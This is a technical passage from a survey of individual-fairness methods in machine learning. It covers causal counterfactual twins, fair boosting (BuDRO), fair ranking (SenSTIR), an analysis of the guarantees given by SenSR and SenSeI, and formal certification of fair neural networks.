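Everything above depends on knowing the equations. Ehyaei and colleagues prove that errors in estimating them matter less as the data grow, but someone must still choose the form of the equations and the graph. For Adult, they assumed that gender, age, country and marital status have no effect on one another, although age obviously affects whether people are married. They also assumed that all four influence education, and that all five influence working hours. CDRO was slightly less robust to shifts in the noise terms than ordinary training on Adult, and they suspect that the linear model fits this dataset poorly.

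Their theory also assumes additive noise, and data alone cannot confirm this assumption. If education instead followed the equation $E = G + (2G - 1)U_E$, which adds the noise term for men and subtracts it for women, men and women would have exactly the same distributions of education as before, because the normal distribution is symmetric. But a man with education 2 would have a twin with education −1, whereas the additive equation gives the twin education 1. Even an experiment that assigned gender at random could not distinguish the two equations, because it would not show the same person as both a man and a woman.

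Hidden common causes can also introduce errors, though not always in the twins. If parents' wealth raises both education and income and the data omit it, a linear regression overestimates the effect of education on income and underestimates the direct effect of gender. The two errors cancel in the twins, so only the distances between other people are wrong. The twins are wrong when the hidden cause is linked to the sensitive attribute. If one ethnic group lives mostly in regions with poor schools and the data omit region, the model attributes the effect of the schools to ethnicity. Some people would accept that attribution, since segregation may be why the group lives there, but the choice should be deliberate.

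Then there is the question of when gender changes. The running example changes it at the start of life and lets all the consequences follow. Someone might instead ask how an employer would have paid the same graduate if she were a woman, or how a lender would treat the same file:

| When gender changes | Twin of (man, 1, 1) |
|---|---|
| Before education | (woman, 0, −2) |
| After education, before the career | (woman, 1, 0) |
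| On the application form | (woman, 1, 1) |

The choice of twin determines which parts of the disadvantage the decision-maker is responsible for correcting. The third twin gives the comparison used in a correspondence study, which tests the lender's own behaviour. With the first, the lender must also make up for disadvantage caused by schools and employers. The equations can produce all three twins, so choosing among them is a moral decision, like choosing the columns of a sensitive subspace.

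Some philosophers and social scientists doubt that the first twin is a meaningful idea. Bertrand and Mullainathan could assign names at random, but nobody can assign a race or a gender and keep the rest of a person fixed. On one view, race consists partly of how others treat its members, including where they can live and which schools admit them. A causal arrow from race to schooling then treats part of race as an effect of it, and asking what the same person would have been like with another race is like asking what a particular chess game would have been like as a game of draughts.

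Part of this objection goes away if the equations are read as adjusting for men's average advantage, which doesn't require assuming there is a particular woman each man would have been. In the linear example, the twin is only used to subtract 1 from a man's education and 3 from his income before comparing him with a woman. Those numbers would still need evidence as estimates of the advantage, and the same amounts would be subtracted for every man, including those who never had it.

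## Decision trees and rankings

SenSR and SenSeI follow the gradient, or slope, of the model's output to find the version of a person on which the model does worst. This doesn't work for a decision tree, which sorts people by a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether an applicant has worked for more than three years, and gives everyone with the same answers the same score. Small changes in experience don't affect the score until the applicant crosses three years, when it jumps. Between jumps the slope is zero, so a gradient search would never leave its starting point.

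Gradient boosting adds up many small trees, fitting each new one to the errors of the earlier ones. Shilova, Sakho and colleagues (2026), in *OT-FairBoost*, call it a popular standard for the tabular data behind most administrative and financial applications. Their method adds a Wasserstein penalty that compares the scores of whole groups, so it enforces group fairness rather than individual fairness. Vargo, Yurochkin and colleagues (2021), in *Individually Fair Gradient Boosting*, keep SenSR's adversary and transport budget, but the adversary chooses from a list instead of running an open-ended search.

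### A finite list of destinations

In their method, BuDRO, the adversary can give a person only the features of somebody in the training data. The person keeps her own label. Let $R_{ij}$ be the loss when a person with label $y_j$ has the features $x_i$, let $C_{ij} = d_x(x_i, x_j)^2$ be the squared fair distance between the two, and let $\Pi_{ij}$ be the weight that the adversary moves from person $j$ to the features of person $i$. The inner problem becomes

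$$\max_{\Pi \ge 0} \; \sum_{i,j} R_{ij}\, \Pi_{ij} \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_i \Pi_{ij} = \frac1n \;\text{ for every } j, \qquad \sum_{i,j} C_{ij}\, \Pi_{ij} \le \varepsilon.$$

The first constraint ensures that all of each person's weight is assigned, and the second is the transport budget. The objective and constraints are linear in $\Pi$, so this is a linear program, the same kind that Xue and colleagues use for auditing. It requires only the model's loss at the listed points, so the model can be discontinuous.

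An example with three loan applicants is small enough to solve by hand. Emily and Lakisha have the same experience and both repaid, so the fair distance between them is 0. Greg defaulted, and his fair distance from each of them is 1. Each applicant has a third of the weight, and the budget is 0.1.

| Features of | Model's chance of repayment | Loss if the label is "repaid" | Loss if the label is "defaulted" |
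|---|---|---|---|
| Emily | 80% | 0.22 | 1.61 |
| Lakisha | 50% | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Greg | 20% | 1.61 | 0.22 |

The adversary first moves all of Emily's weight to Lakisha's features, which raises Emily's loss by 0.47 at zero transport cost. Every other useful move costs 1 per unit of weight. Giving Greg the features of Emily raises the loss by 1.39 per unit, while moving either woman's weight on to Greg's features adds only another 0.92. The adversary therefore spends its whole budget on Greg, moving 0.1 of his 0.333 weight to Emily's features. The average loss rises from 0.380 to 0.675, and a little over half of the increase comes from the zero-cost change of name from Emily to Lakisha.

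The solution also supplies the weights for the next tree. For the logarithmic loss, each example pushes the model's raw score up or down in proportion to its weight times its error, which is the label (1 or 0) minus the predicted probability that the label is 1.

| Features of | Weight as "repaid" | Weight as "defaulted" | Push in ordinary boosting | Push in BuDRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emily | 0 | 0.100 | +0.067 | −0.080 |
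| Lakisha | 0.667 | 0 | +0.167 | +0.333 |
| Greg | 0 | 0.233 | −0.067 | −0.047 |

Ordinary boosting would raise both women's scores. BuDRO pushes Lakisha's up twice as hard and pushes Emily's down, which narrows the gap between them. Emily's score falls only because BuDRO has moved part of Greg's weight to her features while keeping his default as the label. With a budget of zero, her features would have no weight, and Lakisha's score would still be pushed up twice as hard. After adding the tree, the algorithm solves the program again. If Lakisha's score had overtaken Emily's, the algorithm would now shift weight from Lakisha's features to Emily's without using any of the budget.

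### What the list leaves out

Suppose Lakisha had never applied. Emily would have no counterpart at distance zero, and the program would find no discrimination by name, however badly the model would have scored a Lakisha. Vargo and colleagues acknowledge this loss of power. They reduce it slightly by allowing each listed set of features to carry either label, as when Greg's default is assigned to Emily. The restricted worst case can never exceed the full one at the same budget, so a large gap is evidence of unfairness, but a small one may only mean that the data are sparse.

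The destinations in the program don't have to be real people, though. A developer could add a copy of every applicant with the name changed, which would let the adversary use the correspondence study's comparisons. *Fair Training of Decision Tree Classifiers* (2021) uses no lists. It trains trees to give a person the same label as every input that a similarity relation links to them, but it has no transport budget.

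Real neighbours also tend to be further away than imaginary ones. That is probably why the budgets are so much larger than SenSR's: 0.4 on Adult, where SenSR used 0.001. A budget of 0.4 in squared distance would let everybody move by 0.63, which is well over half a standard deviation of age, and some of the people this brings together will differ in ways that ought to matter. (The paper defines the cost as squared distance but leaves out the square in the listing of its final algorithm, so the units of these budgets are not quite certain.)

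### The cost of a longer list

The program has $n^2$ unknowns, which is 1.3 billion for Adult's 36,177 training examples, and BuDRO has to solve a new program for every tree. Vargo and colleagues instead solve the dual, which is the same as SenSR's except that each person's maximum runs only over the listed features. Its only unknown is λ, which can be estimated from small random batches of people. Recovering the plan then requires checking every destination for every person, so doubling the number of people quadruples the time. Storing each person's $m$ nearest neighbours in advance and checking only those reduces the work from $n^2$ to $nm$.

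The recovered plan is approximate because it sends each person's whole weight to one best destination, picking at random when there is a tie. In the example, the right λ is 1.39, where Greg's own features and Emily's are tied as his best destination. The plan moves all of Greg's weight or none of it, so the average transport cost is 0.333 or 0 instead of 0.1. One misplaced person hardly matters among thousands, but ties are common here because the fair metric puts many people at distance 0 and trees often give them identical scores. Vargo and colleagues say it is unclear how good the approximation is. For COMPAS, which has only seven features, they switched to a version with an entropy term, which spreads each person's weight over several destinations.

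BuDRO took 24 minutes to train on Adult, compared with under three and a half for ordinary boosting. These times understate the difference, because BuDRO added only 200 trees and ran on a graphics processor, while ordinary boosting added 1,000 without one. Per tree, BuDRO took 30 to 45 times as long on all three datasets.

### What Vargo and colleagues prove

According to one theorem, boosting with a suitable step size converges to the lowest possible worst-case loss on the training data, provided the loss is convex and smooth and each new tree approximates the downhill direction reasonably well. The proof treats the adversary's weights as fixed when differentiating the worst-case loss, but they change with the model. This matters exactly where the model becomes fair, because the free move switches direction when Emily and Lakisha score the same, which puts a kink in the worst-case loss.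 The worst-case loss is still convex, so any local minimum is a global one, but steps of the size in the theorem could jump back and forth across the kink.

The other theorem shows that the restricted worst case approaches the true one as the data grow, with an error that shrinks like $n^{-1/(2d)}$. It assumes that no region is empty of people, and $d$ measures how quickly the number of people near any point falls as the neighbourhood shrinks. Halving the error takes 64 times as much data when $d = 3$ and about a million times as much when $d = 10$. Vargo and colleagues conclude that a developer can certify a finished model by checking its gap on the training data.

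This seems too generous for trees. The theorem also assumes that the loss changes by at most a fixed amount per unit of fair distance. A tree that splits on years of experience breaks this assumption, because two applicants on either side of the split can be arbitrarily close and still have different losses. The theorem therefore doesn't cover the models BuDRO was designed for, unless they split only on features with a limited set of values.

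### Boosting experiments

The experiments use XGBoost, a standard boosting program, with fair metrics built like SenSR's. The main measure is consistency, the share of test predictions that stay the same when the researchers edit one detail, such as changing every "husband" to "wife". Consistency doesn't depend on the fair metric, so it is a reasonably independent check. Two baselines alter the data before ordinary boosting. Projection removes the sensitive subspace, and reweighing adjusts how much each person counts in training so that group and outcome are unrelated. A third baseline, adversarial debiasing, trains a network whose outputs do not reveal the sensitive attribute. All figures are averages over ten random splits, and accuracy on Adult is the average of the accuracies for high and low earners.

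| Method | Adult: accuracy | Adult: same if husband or wife | Adult: same for any gender and race | COMPAS: accuracy | COMPAS: same for either gender | COMPAS: same for either race |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary boosting | 84.4% | 94.2% | 91.3% | 67.7% | 94.4% | 98.1% |
| BuDRO | 81.5% | 94.4% | 95.7% | 65.2% | 100% | 100% |
| Projection, then boosting | 78.7% | 88.1% | 100% | 67.1% | 87.3% | 100% |
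| Reweighing, then boosting | 78.4% | 85.3% | 94.9% | 66.6% | 78.8% | 81.3% |
| Ordinary neural network | 82.9% | 84.8% | 86.5% | 68.2% | 84.1% | 90.7% |
| SenSR | 78.9% | 93.4% | 98.4% | 65.2% | 97.7% | 98.8% |
| Adversarial debiasing | 81.5% | 80.7% | 84.1% | 67.1% | 85.4% | 81.8% |

On Adult, BuDRO made almost no difference to the husband-and-wife test, which ordinary boosting already passed 94% of the time. It improved results on the gender-and-race test and on a group measure, reducing the largest gender gap in the rate of correct predictions for either income class from 0.200 to 0.146. SenSR did better on both (its gap was 0.087) but was less accurate. Projection is perfect on the gender-and-race test by construction, but it did worse than ordinary boosting on the husband-and-wife test, presumably because the trees relied on the marital columns once gender and race were removed.

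The perfect scores on COMPAS call for some caution. The best BuDRO model there had 68 trees of depth two and a learning rate of 0.000015, so each tree used at most two features for any one defendant. A model that small can reach 100% by never splitting on gender or race, though BuDRO may have caused it to avoid those splits. The largest racial gap also fell, from 0.258 to 0.145.

The most favourable result comes from German credit, a dataset of 1,000 borrowers with age as the sensitive attribute. Editing a borrower's personal status, which combines gender and marital status, left 97.4% of BuDRO's predictions unchanged, compared with 92.0% for ordinary boosting. Accuracy (again averaged over the two classes) was 71.5% for BuDRO and 72.3% for ordinary boosting, a difference well within the variation between splits.

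### When two lists are comparable

A recruiter's search tool ranks candidates, so one person's place depends on who else is on the list. Bower, Yurochkin and colleagues (2021), in *Individually Fair Ranking*, extended the approach to ranking with an algorithm called SenSTIR. IBM's *Papers implemented* lists SenSTIR, SenSR and SenSeI among the training methods in the inFairness library, which has no version of BuDRO.

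The model scores each candidate, then draws the order at random. A candidate's chance of coming first is proportional to the exponential of her score, and each later place is filled by the same rule from the candidates who remain. Three candidates with scores of 2, 1 and 0 have chances of 67%, 24% and 9% of coming first. The randomness helps with fairness because it can give two equally good candidates the same chance of coming first, even though only one of them can.

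Bower and colleagues treat a list as a small population in which each of the $n$ candidates has weight $1/n$. The distance between two lists is the transport distance between these populations, based on the plain fair distance between candidates. For example, one list has candidates with six, four and one years of experience, and another has candidates with different names and one, five and six years. If the fair distance ignores names and counts each year of difference as 1, the best plan matches six with six, four with five and one with one, so the lists are 1/3 apart. Changing every name in a list produces a list at distance 0 from the original, and a fair model should rank the two alike.

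The method then uses transport a second time, to define the adversary's budget for moving the population of lists. The penalty is the same as SenSeI's, with lists in place of people. It measures the change in output between a list $q$ and its altered version $q'$ by $\tfrac12 \| h_\theta(q) - h_\theta(q') \|^2$, where $h_\theta(q)$ contains the scores of all the candidates on the list. Training maximises the average quality of the rankings minus ρ times this penalty. It searches for the worst list by gradient ascent, and each step solves a small transport problem to match the altered candidates with the originals.

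The scores are a convenient but inexact stand-in for the ranking. Adding 1 to everybody's score incurs a penalty even though it changes no one's chances. If two candidates with scores of 3 and 1 exchange all their features, the list as a whole stays the same and the distance is 0, but their scores also swap, so the measured change in output is 4. An exact search would therefore penalise any model that tells candidates apart. SenSTIR's search takes small steps from the original list, so it probably rarely completes such an exchange.

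Similar scores guarantee similar treatment only if the order is random. With scores of 1.01 and 1.00, the random rule puts the first candidate ahead 50.25% of the time, while sorting by score always puts her ahead.

### Ranking experiments

Bower and colleagues used linear scoring models to compare SenSTIR with ordinary training, projection and Fair-PG-Rank, which gives groups exposure in proportion to their merit. They measured accuracy with a standard score that is higher when relevant items are ranked near the top.

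In a synthetic task, an item's relevance was the sum of two features, capped at 5, but the data recorded the second feature as zero for minority items. Ordinary training therefore scored majority items far above equally relevant minority ones. As ρ rose to 0.001, SenSTIR learned to ignore the second feature and the difference nearly vanished. Ignoring this feature also discards useful information, because it separates good majority items from bad ones. Fair-PG-Rank was less stable than ordinary training when the researchers replaced a list with the one most similar to it.

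For a more realistic test, they drew lists of ten people from German credit and used a metric that ignored age and whatever predicted it. They then reversed everybody's gender and compared the two orders with Kendall's tau, which is 1 when all 45 pairs keep their order and 0.96 when one pair of neighbours swaps. SenSTIR reached 1 while remaining fairly accurate, although they had not specified gender as sensitive. Projection did worse than ordinary training. At equal accuracy, SenSTIR also usually beat Fair-PG-Rank on the group exposure measure that Fair-PG-Rank directly optimises. The gender test is less demanding than it looks, since any linear model with no weight on the gender column scores 1. The result still shows that protection against one kind of bias can carry over to another that correlates with it.

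The largest experiment used 33,060 training lists of web pages from a Microsoft search dataset, with a page's quality score as the sensitive attribute. SenSTIR's accuracy fell gradually as ρ increased, while Fair-PG-Rank, which Bower and colleagues had to reimplement for this dataset, could do worse than a random ranking. A search engine should normally care about page quality, so the experiment tests the algorithm at scale but provides little evidence about fairness to people. Bower and colleagues chose this setup because there was no standard ranking dataset with demographic biases.

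## What the guarantees prove

The papers on these methods offer guarantees as well as good test results. Yurochkin and colleagues write that SenSR "provably trains individually fair ML models", and that developers can certify a finished model themselves. Their theorems show that with enough data, the worst-case loss on a sample is close to the worst-case loss in the population. But certifying a particular model requires an upper bound on its worst-case loss. SenSR's gradient search does not produce one, but formal verification, which proves properties of a program instead of testing it, can do so for small networks.

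### How much data SenSR's bound needs

Let $e_n$ be the largest difference, over all models the developer could choose, between the worst-case loss in the population under the true fair metric and the worst-case loss on $n$ training examples under the metric the developer actually has. Both charge squared fair distance. Proposition 3.1 in the paper by Yurochkin and colleagues limits $e_n$ under three assumptions:

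- No two people are more than $D$ apart under either metric.
- The loss lies between 0 and $M$, and for a given label it changes by at most $L$ per unit of fair distance.
- The costs that the two metrics assign to the same move differ by at most $\kappa D^2$.

Then, with probability at least $1 - t$,

$$e_n \le \frac{48\,C}{\sqrt n} + \frac{48 L D^2}{\sqrt{n\varepsilon}} + \frac{L\kappa D^2}{\sqrt\varepsilon} + M\sqrt{\frac{\log(2/t)}{2n}}.$$

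$C$ is the entropy integral, which measures how many substantially different models the class contains. The table gives each term for the Adult dataset, with 36,177 training examples, a budget of 0.001, $t = 0.05$ and $L = D = M = 1$.

| Term | Source of the error | Value for Adult |
|---|---|---|
| $48C/\sqrt n$ | Choosing among many models | $0.25\,C$ |
| $48LD^2/\sqrt{n\varepsilon}$ | Not knowing the multiplier λ in advance | 8.0 |
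| $L\kappa D^2/\sqrt\varepsilon$ | An inaccurate metric | $31.6\,\kappa$ |
| $M\sqrt{\log(2/t)/(2n)}$ | An unlucky sample | 0.007 |

Both worst-case losses lie between 0 and 1, so they differ by at most 1 and a bound of 8 is uninformative. The second term falls to 1 with 2.3 million examples and to 0.1 with 230 million. Even these example counts are too low for Adult, where $D^2$ is larger than 1 since a change of occupation alone can add 2 to the squared distance.

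The second term is large because the proof has to cover every λ from 0 to $L/\sqrt\varepsilon$, and raising λ by 1 can change a person's penalised loss by up to $D^2$. A small budget widens this range and so makes the bound worse.

The third term arises in the same way. Multiplying an error of $\kappa D^2$ in the cost by the largest possible λ gives $L\kappa D^2/\sqrt\varepsilon$. More training examples reduce this term only if they also improve the metric. For two Mahalanobis metrics that each ignore one direction, κ is the sine of the angle between the directions, provided $D$ also limits ordinary distance. Keeping the term below 0.1 would require estimating the sensitive direction to within 0.18 degrees. The two metrics in the earlier hiring example, one ignoring names and the other ignoring whatever predicts gender, have a κ of 0.6, which gives a term of 19. Yurochkin and colleagues call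 this part of their argument crude and say further assumptions would sharpen it.

The assumption about $L$ is also more powerful than it looks. If the loss changes by at most $L$ per unit of fair distance, then moving people raises the average loss by at most $L$ times the average distance. The average squared distance is at most ε, so the average distance is at most $\sqrt\varepsilon$, and

$$\text{robustness gap} \le L\sqrt\varepsilon.$$

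With $L = 1$ and $\varepsilon = 0.001$, every model that meets the assumption has a gap of at most 0.032, whatever the data. The second term of the theorem falls below 0.032 only after 2.3 billion examples. Yurochkin and colleagues point out that $L$ may be much larger than the constant in Dwork's definition, so that most models meeting the assumption are not fair in any meaningful sense. However, a larger $L$ also makes their bound worse. At $L = 100$, the assumption no longer limits the gap, and the second term falls to 0.1 only after 2.3 trillion examples.

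### Models that already ignore the name

When sensitive changes have distance 0, the assumption requires two people who differ only in those changes and have the same label to have the same loss, however large $L$ is. If the metric ignores names, the theorem covers only models whose loss already ignores names. This excludes a neural network that scores Emily above Lakisha, and every unfair network that SenSR passes through during training. For the models the theorem does cover, searching along the sensitive subspace cannot increase the loss. The theorem therefore gives no guarantee for the paper's main case, where a projector assigns distance 0 to sensitive changes.

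The fix is to make changes to the name score add a small amount to the fair distance. Suppose that changing the name score by 1 adds $s$ to the squared distance and changing the experience score by 1 adds 1. A linear loss with weights (1, 1) then changes by at most $L = \sqrt{1/s + 1}$ per unit of fair distance. In the table, $D = 1$ and $\varepsilon = 0.001$, as before.

| Charge for a change of name, $s$ | $L$ | Largest gap the assumption allows | Examples needed for a second term of 0.1 |
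|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.4 | 0.045 | 461 million |
| 0.01 | 10 | 0.32 | 23 billion |
| 0.0001 | 100 | 3.2 | 2.3 trillion |
| 0 | No finite value | No limit | Theorem does not apply |

The theorem's guarantee weakens as the metric comes closer to ignoring names. Cutting the charge from 1 to 0.01 requires about 50 times as much data, and cutting it further to 0.0001 requires about 100 times as much again. The term for an inaccurate metric also grows, from $45\kappa$ in the first row to $3{,}162\kappa$ in the third.

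### Two theorems without this problem

SenSeI's theorem does not limit how fast anything changes. Yurochkin and Sun assume only that no two people are more than $D_x$ apart and no two outputs more than $D_y$ apart. Write $R$ for the average change in output that the adversary can cause in the population, $\hat R$ for the same quantity on the sample, and $J$ for the entropy integral of the class of output differences. With probability at least $1-t$, for every model at once,

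$$|\hat R - R| \le \frac{48}{\sqrt n}\Big(J + \frac{D_x D_y}{\varepsilon}\Big) + D_y\sqrt{\frac{\log(2/t)}{2n}}.$$

The theorem no longer needs $L$, so it covers unfair models, which can give different outputs to two people at distance 0. $L$ is unnecessary because λ can be bounded without it. If λ attains the minimum in the dual formula, that minimum is at least λε. The minimum is also at most $D_y$, because setting λ = 0 gives a value of at most $D_y$. The minimising λ is therefore at most $D_y/\varepsilon$.

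This changes the dependence on the budget from $1/\sqrt\varepsilon$ to $1/\varepsilon$. The theorem's transport cost is plain distance, so the budget that corresponds to SenSR's 0.001 is its square root, 0.032. With both diameters equal to 1, the middle term for a dataset the size of Adult is again 8. If the cost is squared distance, as in the SenSeI experiments, and the budget stays at 0.001, the term rises to 252. Those experiments also used squared differences between logits to measure changes in output. Unless the developer restricts the features and the network's weights, these differences have no upper limit, so $D_y$ is infinite and the theorem does not apply.

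Ehyaei and colleagues still limit how fast the loss can change, but only for part of the adversary's move. Their adversary first chooses a twin and then shifts the twin's talents. The loss may jump between twins, but it must change by at most $L$ per unit of shift. (Their printed inequality omits the size of the shift, but this is the natural reading.) The highest loss among a person's twins then also changes by at most $L$ per unit, since the maximum of several functions cannot change faster than the fastest of them. The same idea should work for SenSR if one replaces each loss with its highest value over all points at distance 0.

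Their Theorem 5 compares the model with the smallest worst-case loss on the sample to the best model in the class. Suppose that the adversary may shift people by an average of $r$ in plain distance, and that the estimated causal distance is wrong by at most $m\,n^{-\gamma}$. With probability at least $1-2t$, the population worst-case loss of the chosen model exceeds the lowest possible one by at most

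$$\frac{96\,C + 96\,L D + 2\sqrt2\,M\sqrt{\log(2/t)}}{\sqrt n} + \frac{2Lm}{n^{\gamma}}.$$

The budget no longer appears in the bound. For squared distance, the second term gains a factor of $D/r$ and the last a factor of $2D/r$. With $L = D = 1$ and Adult's sample size, the second term is 0.50 for plain distance and 16 for squared distance with $r = 0.032$. The 16 is twice SenSR's figure because comparing two models counts the error twice.

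The exponent γ describes how quickly the causal model improves with data. If γ is ½, the usual rate for a regression with the right form, errors in the causal model shrink as fast as the other errors. If γ is ¼, they eventually exceed the other errors as the dataset grows, and halving them takes 16 times as much data. The theorem assumes additive noise throughout, so it does not cover errors from choosing equations of the wrong form.

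### From the best model to the trained one

SenSR's Proposition 3.2 uses the bound on $e_n$ to give a guarantee about training. If some model in the class has a worst-case loss of at most δ in the population, then the model with the lowest worst-case loss on the sample has a robustness gap of at most $\delta + 2e_n$ in the population. The first model's worst-case loss on the sample is at most $\delta + e_n$, and the second model's is no higher. Going back to the population adds at most another $e_n$, so the second model's worst-case loss there is at most $\delta + 2e_n$. The robustness gap is part of that loss and so can't be larger.

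That last step makes the bound much looser. In the earlier example of managers who overlooked suitable women, the best model gives everybody a 65% chance and has a worst-case loss of 0.647. Its gap is 0, but even with unlimited data the proposition guarantees only a gap of at most 0.647. The proposition is informative only when some model is both fair and very accurate. Yurochkin and colleagues acknowledge that a condition of this kind is unavoidable, because training can't find a fair model if the class has none, and finding one is futile if all the fair models perform poorly.

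The proposition also concerns the exact minimiser. The paper says it guarantees that the SenSR algorithm trains a fair model, but the algorithm uses unfinished searches inside a gradient descent that may itself stop far from the minimum. If the trained model's true worst-case loss on the sample is τ above the minimum, the guarantee weakens to $\delta + 2e_n + \tau$, and for a neural network nobody knows τ. Yurochkin and Sun's convergence result has the same limitation, because it shows that SenSeI approaches a stationary point, where the gradient is zero, but this need not be a minimum.

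Proposition 3.3 bounds the difference between the gap on the sample and the gap in the population by $2e_n$ for every model at once, including whichever one gradient descent returns. The printed inequality only limits how far the sample gap can exceed the population gap. A certificate needs the opposite bound, which also follows from the definition of $e_n$. Yurochkin and colleagues conclude that the gap on the sample is a certificate of individual fairness that developers can check for themselves.

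### Why a search cannot issue a certificate

A gradient search gives only a lower bound on the gap on the sample. A large value proves that the model is unfair by this measure, but a small value is inconclusive. The propositions cannot remove this limitation, because they start from the true gap on the sample.

There are two exceptions. A formula gives the exact worst case for the linear losses worked out earlier, and a program can check every destination when there are finitely many.

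Collecting data on more people doesn't help either. Doherty and colleagues found that averaging 50 draws of a Bayesian network's weights, instead of using a single draw, halved the unfairness that their attacks detected. But averaging may also shrink the gradients that the attacks follow, so only an upper bound on the unfairness could show how much of the improvement is real.

With an upper bound on each person's worst case, the statistics would become easy. The huge sample sizes above come from covering every model and every λ at once. For a finished model, the developer can fix λ beforehand and use people who played no part in training. The dual formula then gives an upper limit on the population's worst-case loss, λε plus an average of independent numbers between 0 and $M$. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about such averages, limits the error due to sampling to

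$$M\sqrt{\frac{\log(1/t)}{2n}}.$$

For the 9,045 people held out from Adult's training set, the sampling error bound is 0.013 with $M = 1$ and 95% confidence. This bound needs no assumption about $L$ and holds even when changes to sensitive attributes have zero transport cost. The remaining computational problem is to bound each person's inner maximum from above.

### Checking every pair at once

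*Individual Fairness Guarantees for Neural Networks* (Benussi, Patane and colleagues, 2022) bounds the largest difference in output between any two possible people within a fixed fair distance of each other. This is close to Dwork's original condition. The bound involves no averaging or sampling, and the limit is set directly on the distance between the two people.

Their method turns the network into a mixed-integer linear program, an optimisation problem with linear constraints in which some unknowns must be whole numbers. It works in four steps:

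1. Make two copies of the network, one for each person, with both people's features as unknowns.
2. Cut the curve of each activation function into pieces and enclose every piece between two straight lines. A variable that is either 0 or 1 records which piece applies. For ReLU units this is exact, and for the S-shaped sigmoid 32 grid points bring the error down to about 0.00001.
3. Replace the ellipsoid of comparable people with a box along its axes.
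4. Ask a solver for the largest difference between the two outputs.

The solver keeps narrowing a range that contains the answer to this problem, so the top of the range is a valid upper bound even if the solver runs out of time. Benussi and colleagues stopped it after 180 seconds.

The box in step 3 contains the ellipsoid and a lot of space outside it. In a space with 38 directions that count equally, its corners are $\sqrt{38}$, or about six, times as far away as the limit allows, so the bound may come from a pair of people who are not comparable. The paper's derivation also makes the size of the box proportional to the distance limit, while its final program uses the square of the limit. For limits below 1, the squared version would make the box too small to contain all comparable people, so the bound might not hold for all of them. The square is presumably a misprint, but anyone reusing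 the method should check the code.

Removing only the sensitive columns gave weak guarantees. For every network trained this way, the bound exceeded 0.5 once people could be 0.25 apart, so it could not rule out opposite decisions for them. SenSR did much better. For a SenSR network with one hidden layer of 100 units, the size used in the original Adult experiment, the bound was 0.042, so no two people within the chosen distance could differ by more than 4.2 percentage points in their predicted chance of a high income. None of SenSR's own theorems could have provided this guarantee.

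Benussi and colleagues also put the solver inside the training loop, where it replaces SenSR's gradient search. This reduced the bound for the same network from 0.042 to 0.0007, but training took nine hours. Smaller networks took a long time too:

| Hidden units | Dataset | SenSR | Training with the solver |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | Adult | 17 seconds | 2 hours |
| 64 | Adult | 22 seconds | 5 hours |
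| 16 + 16 | Adult | 22 seconds | 6 hours |
| 16 + 16 | Credit default | 9 seconds | 12 hours |

Checking a finished network takes far less computation than training one this way. Researchers obtained bounds for networks with two layers of up to 2,048 units each. The bounds rose with network size, probably because the solver was still further from the answer after three minutes on larger networks.

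### One person at a time

A bound over all possible people can be high because of somebody who will never apply. Ruoss, Balunović and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Certified Individually Fair Representations*, instead certify the decision about one actual person. They define similarity with a logical rule that a regulator can read. For example, two people are similar if they match on every categorical feature except race and no numerical feature differs by more than a set amount.

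Two parties each train part of the model. A data producer trains an encoder, a network that turns each person's features into a new list of numbers and places similar people close together. A data consumer, such as a bank, trains a classifier on those numbers. To certify a decision, the producer uses a mixed-integer program to find the smallest box around the applicant's encoded position that contains everyone similar to her. The bank then proves that its classifier gives the same answer throughout the box. The bank doesn't need to know the similarity rule or the applicant's original features.

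Training the encoder for this purpose raised the number of certified people by up to 72.6% compared with ordinary encoders. If certification fails for a person, the model may still be fair to them, because the box can include positions that no similar person occupies. Benussi and colleagues object that checking a finite set of people does not rule out unfairness to others. But an applicant who wants to know whether her race could have changed the bank's decision needs only a certificate for her own case.

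### Intervals instead of integers

Wicker and colleagues certify their form of DIF, which averages over people and allows the population to drift. They avoid integer variables by passing a box of inputs through the network layer by layer. A layer that multiplies its inputs by a matrix $W$ transforms the centre of the box like any other input, and multiplies the half-widths by the matrix of absolute values of the entries of $W$. The activation function then acts on the two ends of each interval.

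This method is fast because it treats every unit separately, but that can also make its bounds very loose. Suppose two hidden units both copy the name score, and the output is the first minus the second, so it never depends on the name. If each unit can vary from −0.1 to 0.1, subtracting one range from the other gives −0.2 to 0.2. The method then reports a possible change of 0.4 for a perfectly fair model. Benussi and colleagues' program would find the correct answer of zero, since its constraints link both units to the same score.

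To cover a drifting population, Wicker and colleagues widen each person's box and look for the split of the drift budget among people that makes the average output range widest. They tested networks with two layers of 256 units on three American census datasets, with gender as the sensitive attribute. They compared people within a fair distance of 0.05 and allowed an average drift of 0.1. A certified bound of 1 means the method cannot rule anything out.

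| Training | Income: accuracy | Income: bound | Employment: accuracy | Employment: bound | Health cover: accuracy | Health cover: bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender column removed | 82.0% | 1.000 | 80.9% | 0.999 | 72.1% | 1.000 |
| SenSR | 78.2% | 0.995 | 74.3% | 0.639 | 70.9% | 0.899 |
| Penalty on output range, no drift | 77.1% | 0.130 | 74.3% | 0.178 | 69.9% | 0.288 |
| Penalty on output range, with drift | 72.5% | 0.042 | 72.4% | 0.067 | 68.1% | 0.071 |

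The bound of 0.995 doesn't show that SenSR failed. Benussi and colleagues certified a SenSR network at 0.042, using other data and a smaller network. Much of the difference may come from the looser method that produced the 0.995 bound. The penalties in the last two rows train a network to be both fair and easy to certify, and the table doesn't separate the two effects. On the employment data, though, the first penalty matched SenSR's accuracy with a bound less than a third as high, so a regulator who wants proof would choose that model.

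Training with the penalty that ignores drift never took more than five minutes on a laptop, even with over 4,000 hidden units. Wicker and colleagues describe earlier methods as limited to a few dozen neurons. This is accurate for training, but earlier methods could check larger finished networks. The bounds that Wicker and colleagues compute loosen as the network or the drift budget grows. For a network with two layers of 16 units, raising the budget from 0.01 to 0.2 widened the gap until the upper bound was almost ten times the best lower bound.

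The drift budget has a more concrete meaning in Wicker and colleagues' work than in SenSR. They trained models on data from people in California, measured the Wasserstein distances between the populations of different states, and certified for a drift near the top of that range (0.15 for employment and 0.4 for health cover). The bounds held when they applied the models to the other states.

Two details weaken the claim of a formal guarantee. The first is that the method gives an upper bound only if the optimiser finds the best division of the drift budget. The paper argues that it will, because each output range grows steadily with its box. But a sum of steadily growing functions can have several peaks when one budget is divided among several people. In the paper's comparison with an exhaustive grid search, the optimiser's answer was lower in six of 15 cases, by up to 0.033 where typical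 values were about 0.3. The paper considers errors of this size acceptable, but in those six cases the optimiser's answer is not an upper bound.

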